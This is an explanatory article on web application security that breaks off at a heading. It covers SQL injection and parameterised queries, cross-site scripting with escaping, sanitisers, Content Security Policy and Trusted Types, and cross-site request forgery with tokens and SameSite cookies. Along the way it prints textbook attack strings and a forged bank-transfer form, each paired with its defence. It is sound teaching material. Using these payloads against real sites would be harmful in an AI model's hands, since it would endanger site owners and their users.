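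JavaScript is memory-safe, but that safety depends on the browser's compiler. To save time, the compiler removes checks it calculates are unnecessary. If it wrongly removes the check that a position is inside a buffer, a web page can read or write memory outside that buffer. Apple's Lockdown Mode, a setting for people at high risk of attack, turns off this kind of compilation, which makes pages slower. Browsers also run pages in separate processes with few rights, which limits what an attacker gains from such a mistake.

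## SQL injection and parameterised queries

Memory protection can't stop an attack in which every instruction the processor runs is legitimate. One example is *SQL injection*, which targets the text commands a website sends to the database that holds its accounts, orders and messages. These commands are written in a language called SQL.

### How a login form changes a query

Suppose a website checks a login by looking for an account with the right name and password. (A well-built site would store only hashes of passwords, but the plain version is easier to follow.) The program joins fixed text to whatever the visitor types. If the visitor types "alice" and "rose42", the result is:

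```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' AND password = 'rose42'
```

The single quotation marks show where each value begins and ends. The database *parses* the text, which means that it works out the structure of the command and represents it as a tree. The condition after WHERE looks like this:

```
AND
├── name = 'alice'
└── password = 'rose42'
```

Now an attacker types "alice" as the name and `' OR 'a'='a` as the password. The program joins the pieces as before:

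```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' AND password = '' OR 'a'='a'
```

The first quotation mark in the attacker's input ends the password, so the database reads what follows as part of the command. SQL applies AND before OR, which gives the tree a different shape:

```
OR
├── AND
│   ├── name = 'alice'
│   └── password = ''
└── 'a' = 'a'
```

Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every account, so the database returns them all. If the program only checks that the query returned an account, it logs the attacker in, often as the first user in the table.

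The altered command runs with the rights of the website's database account, which can usually read every customer's records. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns that one field on a web page can let an attacker copy or change the entire database.

Attackers don't need to see the database's answers to learn what it contains. *SQL Injection and Prepared Statements* describes how an attacker can add a yes-or-no question to the query, such as whether a password starts with "a", and watch whether the login succeeds. If the page looks the same either way, the attacker can tell the database to pause when the answer is yes, and time the response.

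### Why filtering and escaping fail

If a website rejects any input that contains a quotation mark, nobody called O'Brien can register. Blocking SQL keywords causes the same problem because some of them are also names, as the security company Snyk points out in *8 best practices to prevent SQL injection attacks*.

*Escaping* keeps the character but marks it as data. In SQL, two single quotation marks in a row inside a value stand for one, so the program changes O'Brien to O''Brien before adding it to the query. This would have stopped the login attack above. But programmers have to remember to escape every input, and even then escaping fails in several situations.

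Some functions escape a quotation mark by putting a backslash before it. In GBK, an encoding for Chinese text, many characters take two bytes, and the second byte can be the same as a backslash. If an attacker sends the first byte of such a character followed by a quotation mark, the function inserts a backslash between them. The database then reads the first byte and the backslash as one Chinese character, which leaves the quotation mark unescaped.

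Database makers have also made mistakes with encodings. *CVE-2025-1094* describes a flaw in the escaping functions of PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The functions could miss quotation marks in wrongly encoded text, which allowed SQL injection if a program passed the result to PostgreSQL's command-line tool.

SQL doesn't require quotation marks around numbers, and escaping can't protect a query that inserts them unquoted. An attacker can replace order number 42 with `42 OR 1=1`, which contains nothing to escape.

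In a *second-order* injection, the program handles the input correctly the first time. Suppose someone registers with the name `admin' --`. The program escapes it, and the database stores the name exactly as the person typed it. When this user later changes their password, another part of the program fetches the stored name and joins it into a new command:

```
UPDATE users SET password = 'new' WHERE name = 'admin' --'
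```

Two hyphens start a comment, which the database ignores, so the command changes the administrator's password. Programmers easily miss this because the name came from their own database.

### How a parameterised query works

A *parameterised query* keeps the values out of the command's text. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder for each value:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
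```

The program and the database then take these steps:

1. The program sends the text with its placeholders.
2. The database parses it and builds the tree, leaving two empty slots.
3. The program sends the name and password separately.
4. The database puts each value in its slot and runs the command.

The database finishes parsing the query before the values arrive, so the values can't add an OR or start a comment. If the attacker types `' OR 'a'='a`, the database looks for an account whose password is those eleven characters. Wrongly encoded text can't change the query either, nor can names read from the database, provided that the query that later uses them also has placeholders.

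Some libraries only imitate parameterised queries. They accept placeholders, but then escape the values and insert them into the command text before sending it, so protection again depends on correct escaping. A standard database library for PHP, a language many websites use, does this by default with MySQL databases. Snyk advises programmers to use real *prepared statements* where they can, because the database then parses the command before the values are added.

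A parameterised query also doesn't restrict who can see the result. If a bank's website looks up the balance of whatever account number a visitor enters, the visitor can enter someone else's number. The program has to check separately that the account belongs to the visitor.

### Parts of a query that need other protection

Placeholders can only stand for values. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) warns that programmers can't parameterise some other parts of a query. The database can't prepare a command without the names of the tables and columns it uses, so those names have to be in the query text from the start.

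Sorting causes the same difficulty. If a shop lets visitors sort products by price and its program supplies the word "price" through a placeholder, many databases will sort by the word itself, which is the same for every product, so the order won't change. The programmer may then go back to joining the visitor's choice into the query text. CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, lists an injection flaw of this kind in the sorting options of ProcessMaker, a business program.

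MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues software flaws, explains that the safe solution is an *allow-list*, a set of choices fixed in the code. If the visitor chooses "price", the program adds a column name that the programmer wrote. It ignores any choice that isn't on the list.

Search forms need queries of varying length, because each box the visitor fills in adds a condition. The program can build such a query safely if it joins only text the programmer wrote and uses a placeholder for every value.

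A *stored procedure* is a small program kept inside the database. It can take its inputs as parameters and still be unsafe if it joins them into a new command and runs the result. Manico's *Query Parameterization Cheat Sheet* shows how to fix such a procedure by binding the values as parameters again when it runs the new command. MITRE adds that the account that runs stored procedures may need extensive permissions, which makes the account a target.

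### From Phrack to MOVEit

rain.forest.puppy (1998) gave an early public description of the attack in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, an article in the hacker magazine Phrack that explained how visitors to a website could add their own commands to a query for Microsoft's database. In *How I hacked PacketStorm* (2000), the same author described using SQL to break into a security website's forum and explained how to fix the problem.

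Programmers in some languages already had the fix, prepared statements, which Java's standard database interface had offered since 1997. MySQL, which many early websites used, added them in 2004, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

The attacks still grew, and in 2008 automated attacks compromised more than half a million websites, according to reports cited by the Pwnie Awards, a set of annual security prizes. A year later, US prosecutors charged Albert Gonzalez and two others with stealing more than 130 million card numbers from the payment company Heartland and several retailers, partly through SQL injection. David C writes that the attacks peaked around 2010 and that years of breaches then led to "better defaults and better approaches".

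SQL injection still causes serious breaches. In 2023 the criminal gang Clop used it to steal data through MOVEit, a program companies use to transfer files. The security company Emsisoft counted 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people affected, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). The gang may have made up to $100 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and FBI Urge Renewed Effort to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws*.

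Attackers exploited at least two more such flaws in 2026. One, in the data analysis tool Metabase, gave administrator access to people without an account (SC Media, *CISA adds Metabase, Windows and Cisco Secure Firewall flaws to exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). The other, in a network management product from Arista, let any logged-in user take full control as an operator (The Hacker News, *Arista Warns of Critical VeloCloud SQL Injection Zero-Day Exploited in Attacks*, 2026).

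### How common the flaw is now

SQL injection came second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). The list also gives the number of flaws of each type that appear in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used:

| Weakness | Rank | Known exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (an attacker's script runs in another site's page) | 1 | 7 |
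| SQL injection | 2 | 4 |
| Cross-site request forgery (one site makes a visitor's browser send an unwanted request to another) | 3 | 0 |
| Operating system command injection | 9 | 20 |

But David C wrote in the same month that SQL injection is "now rarely seen in websites". Both statements can be true, because MITRE counts reported flaws, while he was describing how common SQL injection flaws are in websites.

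MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) bases the ranking on 39,080 vulnerability records published between June 2024 and June 2025. MITRE counts the records for each weakness, averages their severity, rescales both numbers and multiplies them. The score doesn't include how many people use the software or whether anyone has attacked it, so a flaw in a little-used program adds as much to the count as one in MOVEit. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists an SQL injection in version 1.0 of a "Vehicle Showroom Management System" from code-projects, which publishes small sample applications.

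The number of records also depends on how hard people look for flaws. SQL injection gained almost 1,000 records over the previous year's list, but MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) notes that most weaknesses gained records because the total grew. Changes in how organisations classify flaws may also have affected the ranking. AI tools are now producing a flood of new bug reports, according to Geller's *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* (2026). The count could therefore keep rising even if software improves.

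David C gives no figures for websites. The best support for his remark comes from OWASP, a web security non-profit, which measures the share of tested applications that have a given flaw at least once. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (OWASP, 2025) describes SQL injection as low in frequency and high in impact. If only one application in a thousand had the flaw, researchers who tested four million would still find it in 4,000.

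Counts of exploited vulnerabilities also need careful interpretation. SQL injection didn't make the top ten when MITRE applied its scoring method to 182 exploited vulnerabilities. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* suggests that attackers may prefer flaws that let them run code, and that some attacks are harder to detect than others. These factors may partly explain the zero for cross-site request forgery. The catalogue also lists each flaw once, regardless of how many victims it had, so the flaw that Clop used against thousands of organisations is a single entry.

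### Making the safe query the default

Programmers could use parameters to protect the values in their queries for more than a decade before SQL injection attacks peaked. The fix spread slowly because they had to know about it and choose it for every query. PHP's original MySQL library had no prepared statements, so people who learned from it learned to build queries by joining strings. PHP removed that library in 2015.

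Many web frameworks now come with a *query builder*. The programmer asks for accounts with a certain name, and the library writes the SQL and passes the name as a parameter. This lets people who have never heard of SQL injection avoid it in most of their code. But these libraries usually also accept handwritten SQL for unusual queries, and Snyk warns that programmers can still introduce SQL injection there.

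It is hard to say how much of the decline came from better defaults, since scanners and training improved over the same years. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA blames the survival of old flaws on company culture and slow adoption rather than technical obstacles. In their 2024 alert, CISA and the FBI asked software makers to give their developers libraries that are secure by default.

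A stricter kind of library accepts a query only if its text is constant, which means the programmer wrote all of it in the source code. Python has had a type for such text, called LiteralString, since 2022. If a programmer joins a visitor's input to a query, a checking tool reports an error before the program runs. The program can still choose between several constant pieces, so sorting options and search forms work as before. Python doesn't enforce the rule by itself, so the library has to declare that its queries must be of this type, and the programmer has to run the checker.

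## Cross-site scripting: escaping, content policies and Trusted Types

Websites also join text to build the pages they send out, which can cause an injection in the visitor's browser. Suppose a recipe site lets people comment, and its program puts each comment between two tags of HTML, the language that describes a page's structure. If someone submits `<script>alert(1)</script>` as a comment, the page contains:

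```
<p><script>alert(1)</script></p>
```

The browser treats the comment as a script and runs it. This one only opens a box showing the number 1, as testers usually do to demonstrate the flaw. But it runs with the rights of the recipe site's origin, so a malicious script could read what the visitor sees there and send requests as the logged-in visitor.

This attack is called *cross-site scripting*, or XSS. The same-origin policy doesn't stop it because the script is part of a page from the right origin. Encryption doesn't help either, since the site itself sent the script.

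### Stored, reflected and DOM-based attacks

The comment is an example of a *stored* attack. The site saves the script and sends it to everyone who opens the page.

A *reflected* attack puts the script in a link. Suppose the site's search page repeats the visitor's search term, as in "Results for soup". An attacker sends someone this link:

```
https://recipes.example/search?q=<script>alert(1)</script>
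```

The server copies the search term from the address into the page, and the script runs in the browser of the person who opened the link.

In a *DOM-based* attack, the mistake is in the page's own JavaScript. The DOM, or document object model, is the tree of elements that the browser builds from a page and that scripts can change. Suppose the site greets newsletter readers by name, and a script takes the name from the part of the address after the # sign:

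```
greeting.innerHTML = decodeURIComponent(location.hash.slice(1))
```

When a script assigns text to `innerHTML`, the browser parses the text as HTML. An attacker can therefore send this link:

```
https://recipes.example/welcome#<img src=x onerror=alert(1)>
```

The image doesn't exist, so the browser runs the code in `onerror`. Browsers don't send the part of a URL after the # sign to the server, so the server can't filter or record the attack.

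### One page, several languages

A database can parse a query before the values arrive. A web server usually sends a page as one piece of text with the visitor's words already in it. The page also mixes HTML with web addresses, JavaScript and styling rules, which all have their own special characters. The right way to escape a piece of text therefore depends on where it goes. Suppose a visitor chooses the name `Tom & "Jo" <3`:

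| Where the name goes | Escaped form | What the escaping prevents |
|---|---|---|
| HTML text | `Tom &amp; "Jo" &lt;3` | `<` could start a tag |
| A quoted HTML attribute, such as an image's description | `Tom &amp; &quot;Jo&quot; &lt;3` | `"` would end the attribute |
| A search term in a web address | `Tom%20%26%20%22Jo%22%20%3C3` | `&` would start another search setting |
| A quoted string in a script block | `Tom & \"Jo\" \u003C3` | `"` would end the string, and `</script>` would end the whole block |

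The attribute version is also safe in HTML text, so many libraries use it for both. It doesn't work in links or script blocks. In a link, the browser turns `&amp;` back into `&` before it uses the address, which cuts the search term off after "Tom". In a script block, the browser doesn't decode HTML escapes, so the script gets a name with the escape codes still in it.

Escaping for the wrong language can also leave a site open to attack. Suppose a page has a button that greets the visitor:

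```
<button onclick="greet('NAME')">
```

Suppose a program inserts a user's name into the JavaScript call `greet('name')` inside an HTML attribute. An attacker enters the name `'+alert(1)+'`, and the program escapes the quotation marks for HTML. The browser decodes the attribute before it runs the JavaScript, so it runs `greet(''+alert(1)+'')`. The program should have escaped the name for JavaScript first and then for HTML.

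Some input needs a check instead of escaping. If the site links to a home page address that a member enters, the member can enter `javascript:alert(1)`, which makes the browser run code when someone clicks the link. Escaping leaves this address unchanged, so the program has to check that the address starts with `http:` or `https:`.

### Templates that escape by context

Most sites build their pages from *templates*, which have slots for values. Many template systems escape every value for HTML by default. Escaping protects text and quoted attributes, but not the button or the home page link.

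A *contextual* template system, such as the one in Go's standard library, parses the template to find which language surrounds each slot, then applies the matching escaping. It would escape the name on the button for JavaScript and then for HTML, and replace the `javascript:` address with a harmless one. This prevents the flaw when the server builds the page. It is the closest equivalent of a parameterised query, because the system works out the structure from the programmer's text alone.

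Programmers can still turn off the escaping by marking a value as already safe. Server templates also don't control what scripts later do in the browser. Scripts can display plain text safely by assigning it to `textContent` instead of `innerHTML`, because the browser doesn't parse text assigned to `textContent` as HTML.

### Sanitisers

Escaping doesn't work when users are meant to write HTML, as in emails or forum posts with bold type, because readers would see the tags. A *sanitiser* instead parses the input and removes every element and attribute that isn't on an allow-list. Sites have mostly used libraries such as DOMPurify for this.

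Braun, in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()*, explains a weakness in this method. The library parses the input, removes the dangerous parts and turns the result back into text. The browser parses that text again when the page inserts it, and may get a different result because the meaning of HTML depends on the surrounding element. For example, browsers treat the contents of a `style` element as plain text in ordinary HTML but as markup inside an SVG drawing. In *mutation XSS*, an attacker writes input that is harmless when the library parses it but becomes a script when the browser parses it again.

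Braun helped write the standard for the Sanitizer API, which builds a sanitiser into the browser. When a script calls `greeting.setHTML(input)`, the browser parses the input once, in the element where it will appear, then removes the dangerous parts and inserts the rest. The function doesn't return the cleaned text, so a programmer can't accidentally put it in a different element.

According to MDN's *Element* reference page, `setHTML` always removes certain content, including scripts, embedded frames and event handlers such as `onerror`, even if the programmer's settings allow it. But MDN warns that the cleaned HTML may be unsafe again if a programmer reads it back out of the page and assigns it to another element's `innerHTML`.

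The sanitiser prevents the flaw when a script inserts the HTML, provided that programmers always use `setHTML`. Firefox 148 was the first browser with the standard version, in February 2026, according to Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*. Jack J's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* also lists Chrome and Edge from version 146, but not Safari, so sites that need to support every major browser still need a library as well.

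### Content Security Policy

*Content Security Policy*, or CSP, can protect visitors when a site has failed to escape or sanitise untrusted input. The site sends a list of rules with each page, and the browser runs only the scripts that the rules allow. An injected script that breaks the rules doesn't run, although the flaw that let it in remains.

Early policies listed the hosts that scripts could come from:

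```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' cdn.example
```

This policy allows scripts from the site's own origin and from `cdn.example`. It blocks *inline* scripts, which are written directly into the page, so it would stop the attacks on the recipe site. But many sites have inline scripts of their own. If a site adds the setting `'unsafe-inline'` to keep these working, the attacker's inline scripts work too.

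In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google (2016) tested how much protection such policies gave. They used a search index of about 106 billion web addresses and found 26,011 distinct policies across roughly 1.7 million hosts. An attacker who had found an XSS flaw could have bypassed 94.72% of these policies. The share was almost the same among the 22,425 that tried to control scripts.

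Many of those 22,425 policies had several weaknesses:

- 88% allowed inline scripts.
- 79% listed at least one host that an attacker could exploit.
- 21% allowed scripts from any host.
- 9% didn't restrict plug-ins such as Flash, which could also run scripts.

Even careful sites could be attacked through the hosts they allowed. Many hosts supplied data as a script that began with a function name taken from the request. If a site's policy allowed such a host, an attacker could inject a script tag that loaded `/data?callback=alert(1)//` from it. The host would reply with a script that began with `alert(1)`, and the browser would run it because the policy allowed the host.

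Of the 15 hosts that policies listed most often, 14 had something an attacker could use, although two were dangerous only if the policy had another weak setting. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass about 95% of policies with that many. They could bypass 51% of the 2,437 policies that had no obviously unsafe settings. The study measured whether the policies would stop an attack, not how many of the sites had an XSS flaw.

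Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended *nonces* instead of lists of hosts. A nonce is a random value that the server creates each time it sends a page. The server puts it in the policy and in the tags of its own scripts:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'nonce-k7Qx92'

<script nonce="k7Qx92" src="/menu.js"></script>
```

The attacker can't guess the nonce, so the browser won't run an injected script, even one loaded from a host that the site uses. But the server has to generate a new nonce each time it sends the page. If a cache stores the page and sends everyone the same copy, an attacker can read the nonce and add it to the injected script tag.

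Scripts often load other scripts, which don't have the nonce. The researchers therefore proposed a setting called `'strict-dynamic'`, which lets a script with a valid nonce load others. Google first used a list of hosts for Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users. During 2015 it had to make five major changes to the policy, and the list grew to 15 long entries, at least one of which an attacker could exploit. After Google switched to nonces and `'strict-dynamic'`, it didn't need to change the policy again before the paper appeared.

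The researchers looked at hundreds of XSS flaws in Google's internal records and expected nonces to stop attacks on a large majority of them. A nonce doesn't help if the attacker's text ends up inside a script that has the nonce. Injected HTML can also do harm without a script, for example by making a form send what the visitor types to the attacker.

### Trusted Types

With `'strict-dynamic'`, a nonce also can't stop the site's own script from loading another script from an address the attacker chose. *Trusted Types* deals with such DOM-based flaws by checking what the site's own scripts pass to *sinks*, the places where text can turn into code. Examples are `innerHTML`, the address of a script, and `eval`, which runs text as JavaScript.

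When a site turns on Trusted Types, the browser rejects ordinary text at a sink and accepts only objects made by a conversion function written by the site's programmers. For the newsletter greeting, this function might pass the name through a sanitiser.

The browser rejects ordinary text even if it is harmless, so a programmer who tested the greeting script with a normal name would see it fail and find the mistake before an attacker did. Security reviewers can concentrate on the conversion functions instead of every line that changes the page. Trusted Types prevents DOM-based XSS at these sinks if the conversion functions are correct. It doesn't check the HTML that the server sends, so the server still has to escape comments and search terms.

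The Sanitizer API makes Trusted Types easier to adopt. A site can block `innerHTML` completely and still use `setHTML`, which needs no conversion function because it always sanitises its input.

Wang (2025) announced in *Intent to ship*, a notice to Firefox's developers, that Firefox would turn on Trusted Types by default from version 148. Chrome had supported it since version 83, released in 2020, and Safari since version 26. All the major browser engines have supported it since February 2026, according to web.dev's *February 2026 Baseline monthly digest* (2026).

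Google also checks for such mistakes before a program runs. Its engineers Pei Wang, Julian Bangert and Christoph Kern described the method in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (2021). A tool rejects code that directly uses dangerous APIs such as `innerHTML`. Programmers must use replacements that escape or check their input, or that accept only a special type for safe HTML. This makes cross-site scripting flaws hard to write, much as Rust does with memory-safety mistakes.

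The engineers reported that XSS flaws in Google's code became less common over two years of use. The result is encouraging, but Google can require tens of thousands of engineers to use the same libraries and has specialists to help them. Smaller companies depend more on their frameworks. In a separate case study, Google engineers adapted Angular, a popular web framework, to work with Trusted Types, so sites built with Angular can turn on the check without rewriting the framework.

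### What websites use now

Helme's *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* found a content policy on 170,057 of the 819,002 popular sites that responded, up from 1,365 in August 2015. Of these policies, 46.8% contained `'unsafe-inline'`. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a survey of the web in 2025, found it in 92%, but counted only policies that set rules for scripts. Helme counted all policies, including those that only stop other sites from showing the page in a frame or make the browser use encryption.

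Neither percentage shows exactly how many policies are weak. A policy without `'unsafe-inline'` may not restrict scripts at all, and browsers ignore `'unsafe-inline'` if the policy also has a nonce. The share of policies with nonces is more informative. Helme found nonces in 24.7% of policies, or on about one in twenty of the sites that responded. In 2016, Weichselbaum and colleagues found them in under 1% of the policies they examined, although they counted distinct policies instead of sites. Helme looked only at home pages, so he may have missed stricter policies on login and payment pages.

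Trusted Types is much rarer. Helme found 318 sites that required it, or 0.2% of those with a policy. HTTP Archive found one Trusted Types rule in 12% of the policies on mobile pages and could not explain why. Every copy sends its error reports to the same Android-related path, so the rule probably comes from one widely used service.

Helme's company, Report URI, sells a service that collects reports from content policies. Its page *10 years of watching the web* explains why sites keep `'unsafe-inline'`. To remove it safely, a site's developers have to find every inline script on every page, including those added by other companies, and a mistake can break the site. They can first use a report-only mode, in which the browser reports what the policy would block but still runs it. Report URI benefits commercially from this advice, but Mozilla also says that sites have been slow to adopt strong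 policies because existing sites would need changes and the policies require expert attention.

### Why the flaw still ranks first

Cross-site scripting is still first in MITRE's ranking of software weaknesses, partly because the best defences protect only code that uses them. A new site can use contextual templates and Trusted Types from the start, but an old one may have thousands of places where a program joins text into a page, and a mistake in one of them is enough for an attack. Browser makers can't make `innerHTML` remove scripts and event handlers by default, because existing pages rely on its current behaviour.

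Third-party scripts, such as those for ads, analytics and chat windows, can also introduce flaws. A DOM-based flaw in a popular chat window affects every site that loads it. Developers of those sites often can't fix the script themselves, and they may have to loosen their content policies to keep it working.

Sites that accept HTML from users can't prevent cross-site scripting by escaping everything. A webmail service, for example, has to display formatted messages from strangers, so its sanitiser has to handle every feature that browsers add to HTML. Chrome's developers gave this as a reason for building a sanitiser into the browser, arguing in *Intent to Ship*, their notice about the Sanitizer API, that a built-in one is easier to strengthen and keep up to date.

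## The same-origin policy, cookies and cross-site request forgery

A script injected into a bank's page can read the customer's balance because it runs in the bank's origin. A script on another site the customer visits runs in a different origin and can't. But it can make the customer's browser send a request to the bank, which the bank may accept as the customer's own.

### Which addresses share an origin

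Two addresses share an origin only if their scheme, host and port all match:

| First address | Second address | Same origin? | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `https://bank.example/login` | `https://bank.example/accounts/42` | Yes | Only the path, which doesn't count |
| `https://bank.example/` | `http://bank.example/` | No | The scheme (and the default port) |
| `https://bank.example/` | `https://blog.bank.example/` | No | The host |
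| `https://bank.example/` | `https://bank.example:8443/` | No | The port, which is 443 for https by default |

The scheme matters because anyone who controls the network, such as the owner of a rogue wireless router, can alter a page sent over plain http. Barth explains that if the two addresses in the second pair shared an origin, a script the attacker added to the unencrypted page could read the encrypted one.

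### What the policy forbids and permits

Under the same-origin policy, if `attacker.example` displays the bank's accounts page in a frame, the customer can see the page but the attacker's script can't read it. The script also can't read the bank's reply to a request it sends. PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* explains that this rule exists because the browser may send the user's login details with the request, so the reply could contain their private messages or emails.

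The same-origin policy mostly allows embedding. A page can show images, apply style sheets and run scripts from any origin, but it usually can't read the files themselves. Embedding still leaks some information, such as an image's width and height. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* warns sites not to rely on the policy to protect data in a format that is also valid JavaScript, because another page can run it as a script.

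A page can also send requests to other origins, such as by linking to them or submitting forms to them. These requests use the web's two most common methods, GET (normally for fetching a page) and POST (normally for submitting something). The page can't use other methods, such as PUT and DELETE, or add its own headers unless the other server agrees. W3C points out that banning all requests to other origins would also ban links between sites.

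### Reading with the server's consent

Some sites want other origins to read their data. *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing*, or CORS, lets a server agree to this. Suppose a script on `budget.example` requests exchange rates from the bank. The browser adds a header that names the script's origin, and the bank replies with a header of its own:

```
Origin: https://budget.example

Access-Control-Allow-Origin: https://budget.example
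```

The browser then lets the script read the rates. If the bank's header is missing or names a different origin, the script gets an error. A server can allow every origin with `*`, unless the request carried the user's cookies. In that case, the server has to name the origin and also send `Access-Control-Allow-Credentials: true`.

If the script tries to send a DELETE request or add its own header, the browser first sends a *preflight* request, which describes the intended request without carrying it out. The browser sends the real request only if the server's response allows it.

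CORS doesn't stop a page from submitting a harmful form to another site. An ordinary form submission needs no preflight, so the server receives the form and acts on it. CORS only determines whether the page that submitted the form can read the reply.

### Cookies as ambient authority

When a customer logs in, the bank's server sends the browser a *cookie*, a small piece of text that in this case contains a long random number identifying the session. The browser stores the cookie and attaches it to later requests to the bank, so the bank can recognise the customer without asking for the password on every page.

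Traditionally, browsers attached cookies to a request based on its destination, regardless of which page had caused it. West and Goodwin (2016), in *draft-west-first-party-cookies*, describe cookies as a form of ambient authority for this reason. An attacker can use the authority of the customer's cookie without ever seeing it, by getting the customer's browser to send a request.

Cookies are also older than the modern concept of an origin, and their boundaries are different. A page on `blog.bank.example` can set a cookie that the browser sends to `bank.example`, even though the two are separate origins.

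### A forged bank transfer

*Cross-site request forgery*, or CSRF, exploits this automatic use of cookies. Suppose the bank identifies customers only by their cookie, and the browser attaches that cookie to every request to the bank. An attacker puts this form on a page at `attacker.example`:

```
<form action="https://bank.example/transfer" method="post">
  <input type="hidden" name="to" value="mallory">
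  <input type="hidden" name="amount" value="1000">
</form>
<script>document.forms[0].submit()</script>
```

The attack then takes five steps:

1. The customer logs in to the bank, and the browser stores the session cookie.
2. The customer opens the attacker's page in another tab without logging out.
3. The script on that page submits the hidden form.
4. The browser attaches the bank's cookie because the request is going to the bank.
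5. The bank finds the customer's session and transfers 1,000 to Mallory.

The bank receives a request like this, shortened to the relevant lines:

```
POST /transfer HTTP/1.1
Host: bank.example
Cookie: session=8f3k2v
Origin: https://attacker.example
Sec-Fetch-Site: cross-site

to=mallory&amount=1000
```

The same-origin policy prevents the attacker's script from reading the bank's reply, but the attacker doesn't need the reply.

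The browser is a confused deputy here, like Hardy's compiler, as Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues note in *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection*. It sends the customer's cookie with a request from an attacker who has no right to the account. The attacker's script ran only in the attacker's own origin, and the bank treated "mallory" as an account name and 1000 as an amount, so no data became code. Escaping and parameterised queries can't help because the request is well formed.

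Gmail had a flaw of this kind in 2007, according to *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008). In the paper's account, an attacker used the flaw to add a filter that forwarded a man's email, and then took over his website's domain. According to a footnote, the man later repudiated the story, but the flaw was real.

### Secret tokens

The bank can put a *token*, a long random value, in a hidden field of its own transfer form:

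```
<input type="hidden" name="token" value="q7Zt1x...">
```

The server accepts a transfer only if the request includes the right token for the customer's session. The attacker's form lacks this token because the browser, which attaches cookies automatically, doesn't add tokens to other sites' forms. The attacker can't get the token from the bank's page either, because the same-origin policy stops the attacker's site from reading that page.

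Some sites avoid storing tokens on the server by placing the same random value in a cookie and in the form, then checking that the two match. An attacker who controls `blog.bank.example` can defeat the simplest version by setting the cookie themselves and putting the same value in the forged form. The site can prevent this by calculating the token from the session identifier with a secret key. It can also give the cookie a name that starts with `__Host-`, because browsers don't let other hosts set such cookies.

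Barth and colleagues found that many sites and tools made mistakes with tokens. NoForge, a tool that added them to pages automatically, also put them in links to other websites. Anyone who ran one of those websites could then collect a visitor's token and use it to forge requests. Many web frameworks now generate and check tokens, but developers still have to make sure that every form which changes something uses them, and MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)* warns that they need to know where all those forms are.

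### Checking where a request came from

The bank could instead reject any transfer request that started on another site. Browsers have long sent a header called Referer (the misspelling is standard), which contains the address of the page that caused a request. But some requests arrive without it. If the bank accepts those, an attacker can get past the check by making the browser omit the header. Facebook's login form had this weakness in 2008.

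Barth and colleagues measured how many legitimate users a stricter check would block. They spent $200 on online adverts that made browsers send test requests to their servers, and collected results from 283,945 displays of the adverts over four days. The header was missing or wrong for about 3–11% of requests over plain http, but only 0.05–0.22% over https. Encryption stops equipment on the network from removing the header, so they concluded that networks, not browsers, were usually responsible. Networks probably removed it for privacy, since the full address of a page can reveal what someone searched for. Because so few https requests were affected, a strict check was practical for sites that used https, including for their login forms.

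They also proposed the Origin header, which leaves out the private part of the address. In the forged transfer, the header contains only `https://attacker.example`, so the bank can reject the request. If the browser needs to hide the origin, it sends `null`, which the bank should also reject. The researchers needed only three lines of firewall rules to check the header on a server.

Browsers adopted the header, although some didn't send it with every POST request until about 2020. The check also requires the server to know its own public address. This can be difficult when another machine receives the requests first and changes the host name before passing them on, as Filippo Valsorda (2025) explains in *Cross-Site Request Forgery*.

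### SameSite cookies

West and Goodwin proposed changing when browsers attach cookies. A site can now give each cookie a `SameSite` setting:

- With `Strict`, the browser attaches the cookie only to requests that start on the same site. A customer who follows a link to the bank from an email arrives logged out.
- With `Lax`, the browser also attaches it when the user follows an ordinary link from another site, but not when another site submits a POST form.
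- With `None`, the browser attaches it whichever site caused the request.

If the bank sets its session cookie to `Lax`, the forged transfer arrives without the cookie, so the bank treats it as coming from someone who isn't logged in.

Many sites never choose a `SameSite` setting for their cookies, so the browser's default matters. In 2020 Chrome began to treat cookies without the setting as `Lax`, and Edge did the same, according to web.dev's *SameSite cookies explained*. The change broke some sites that let people log in through another company, because that company's login page may send the user back with a POST request. Chrome therefore exempted new cookies from the new default for their first two minutes, so a forged transfer could still succeed soon after the customer logged in.

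Mozilla announced in *Changes to SameSite Cookie Behavior* that it would also adopt the new default. It turned the default on in Firefox 96 but withdrew it after many sites broke. It later closed the bug tracker entry *Enable sameSite=lax by default* without making the change. Mozilla's Frederik Braun, quoted in Willison (2024), said that browsers couldn't ship the default without the two-minute exception, and that the exception still allowed many of the attacks.

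Apple also tried the new default in test versions of iOS 18 and macOS Sequoia. *Update remaining tests to conform to new SameSite=Lax by default cookie behavior* (Wolfe, 2024) confirmed that the change was intentional. The next month, *Undo test changes expecting SameSite=Lax cookies by default* appeared in the records of WebKit, Safari's browser engine, so Apple had probably withdrawn the default. The bank therefore can't rely on it and should choose a SameSite setting itself.

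### Fetch Metadata

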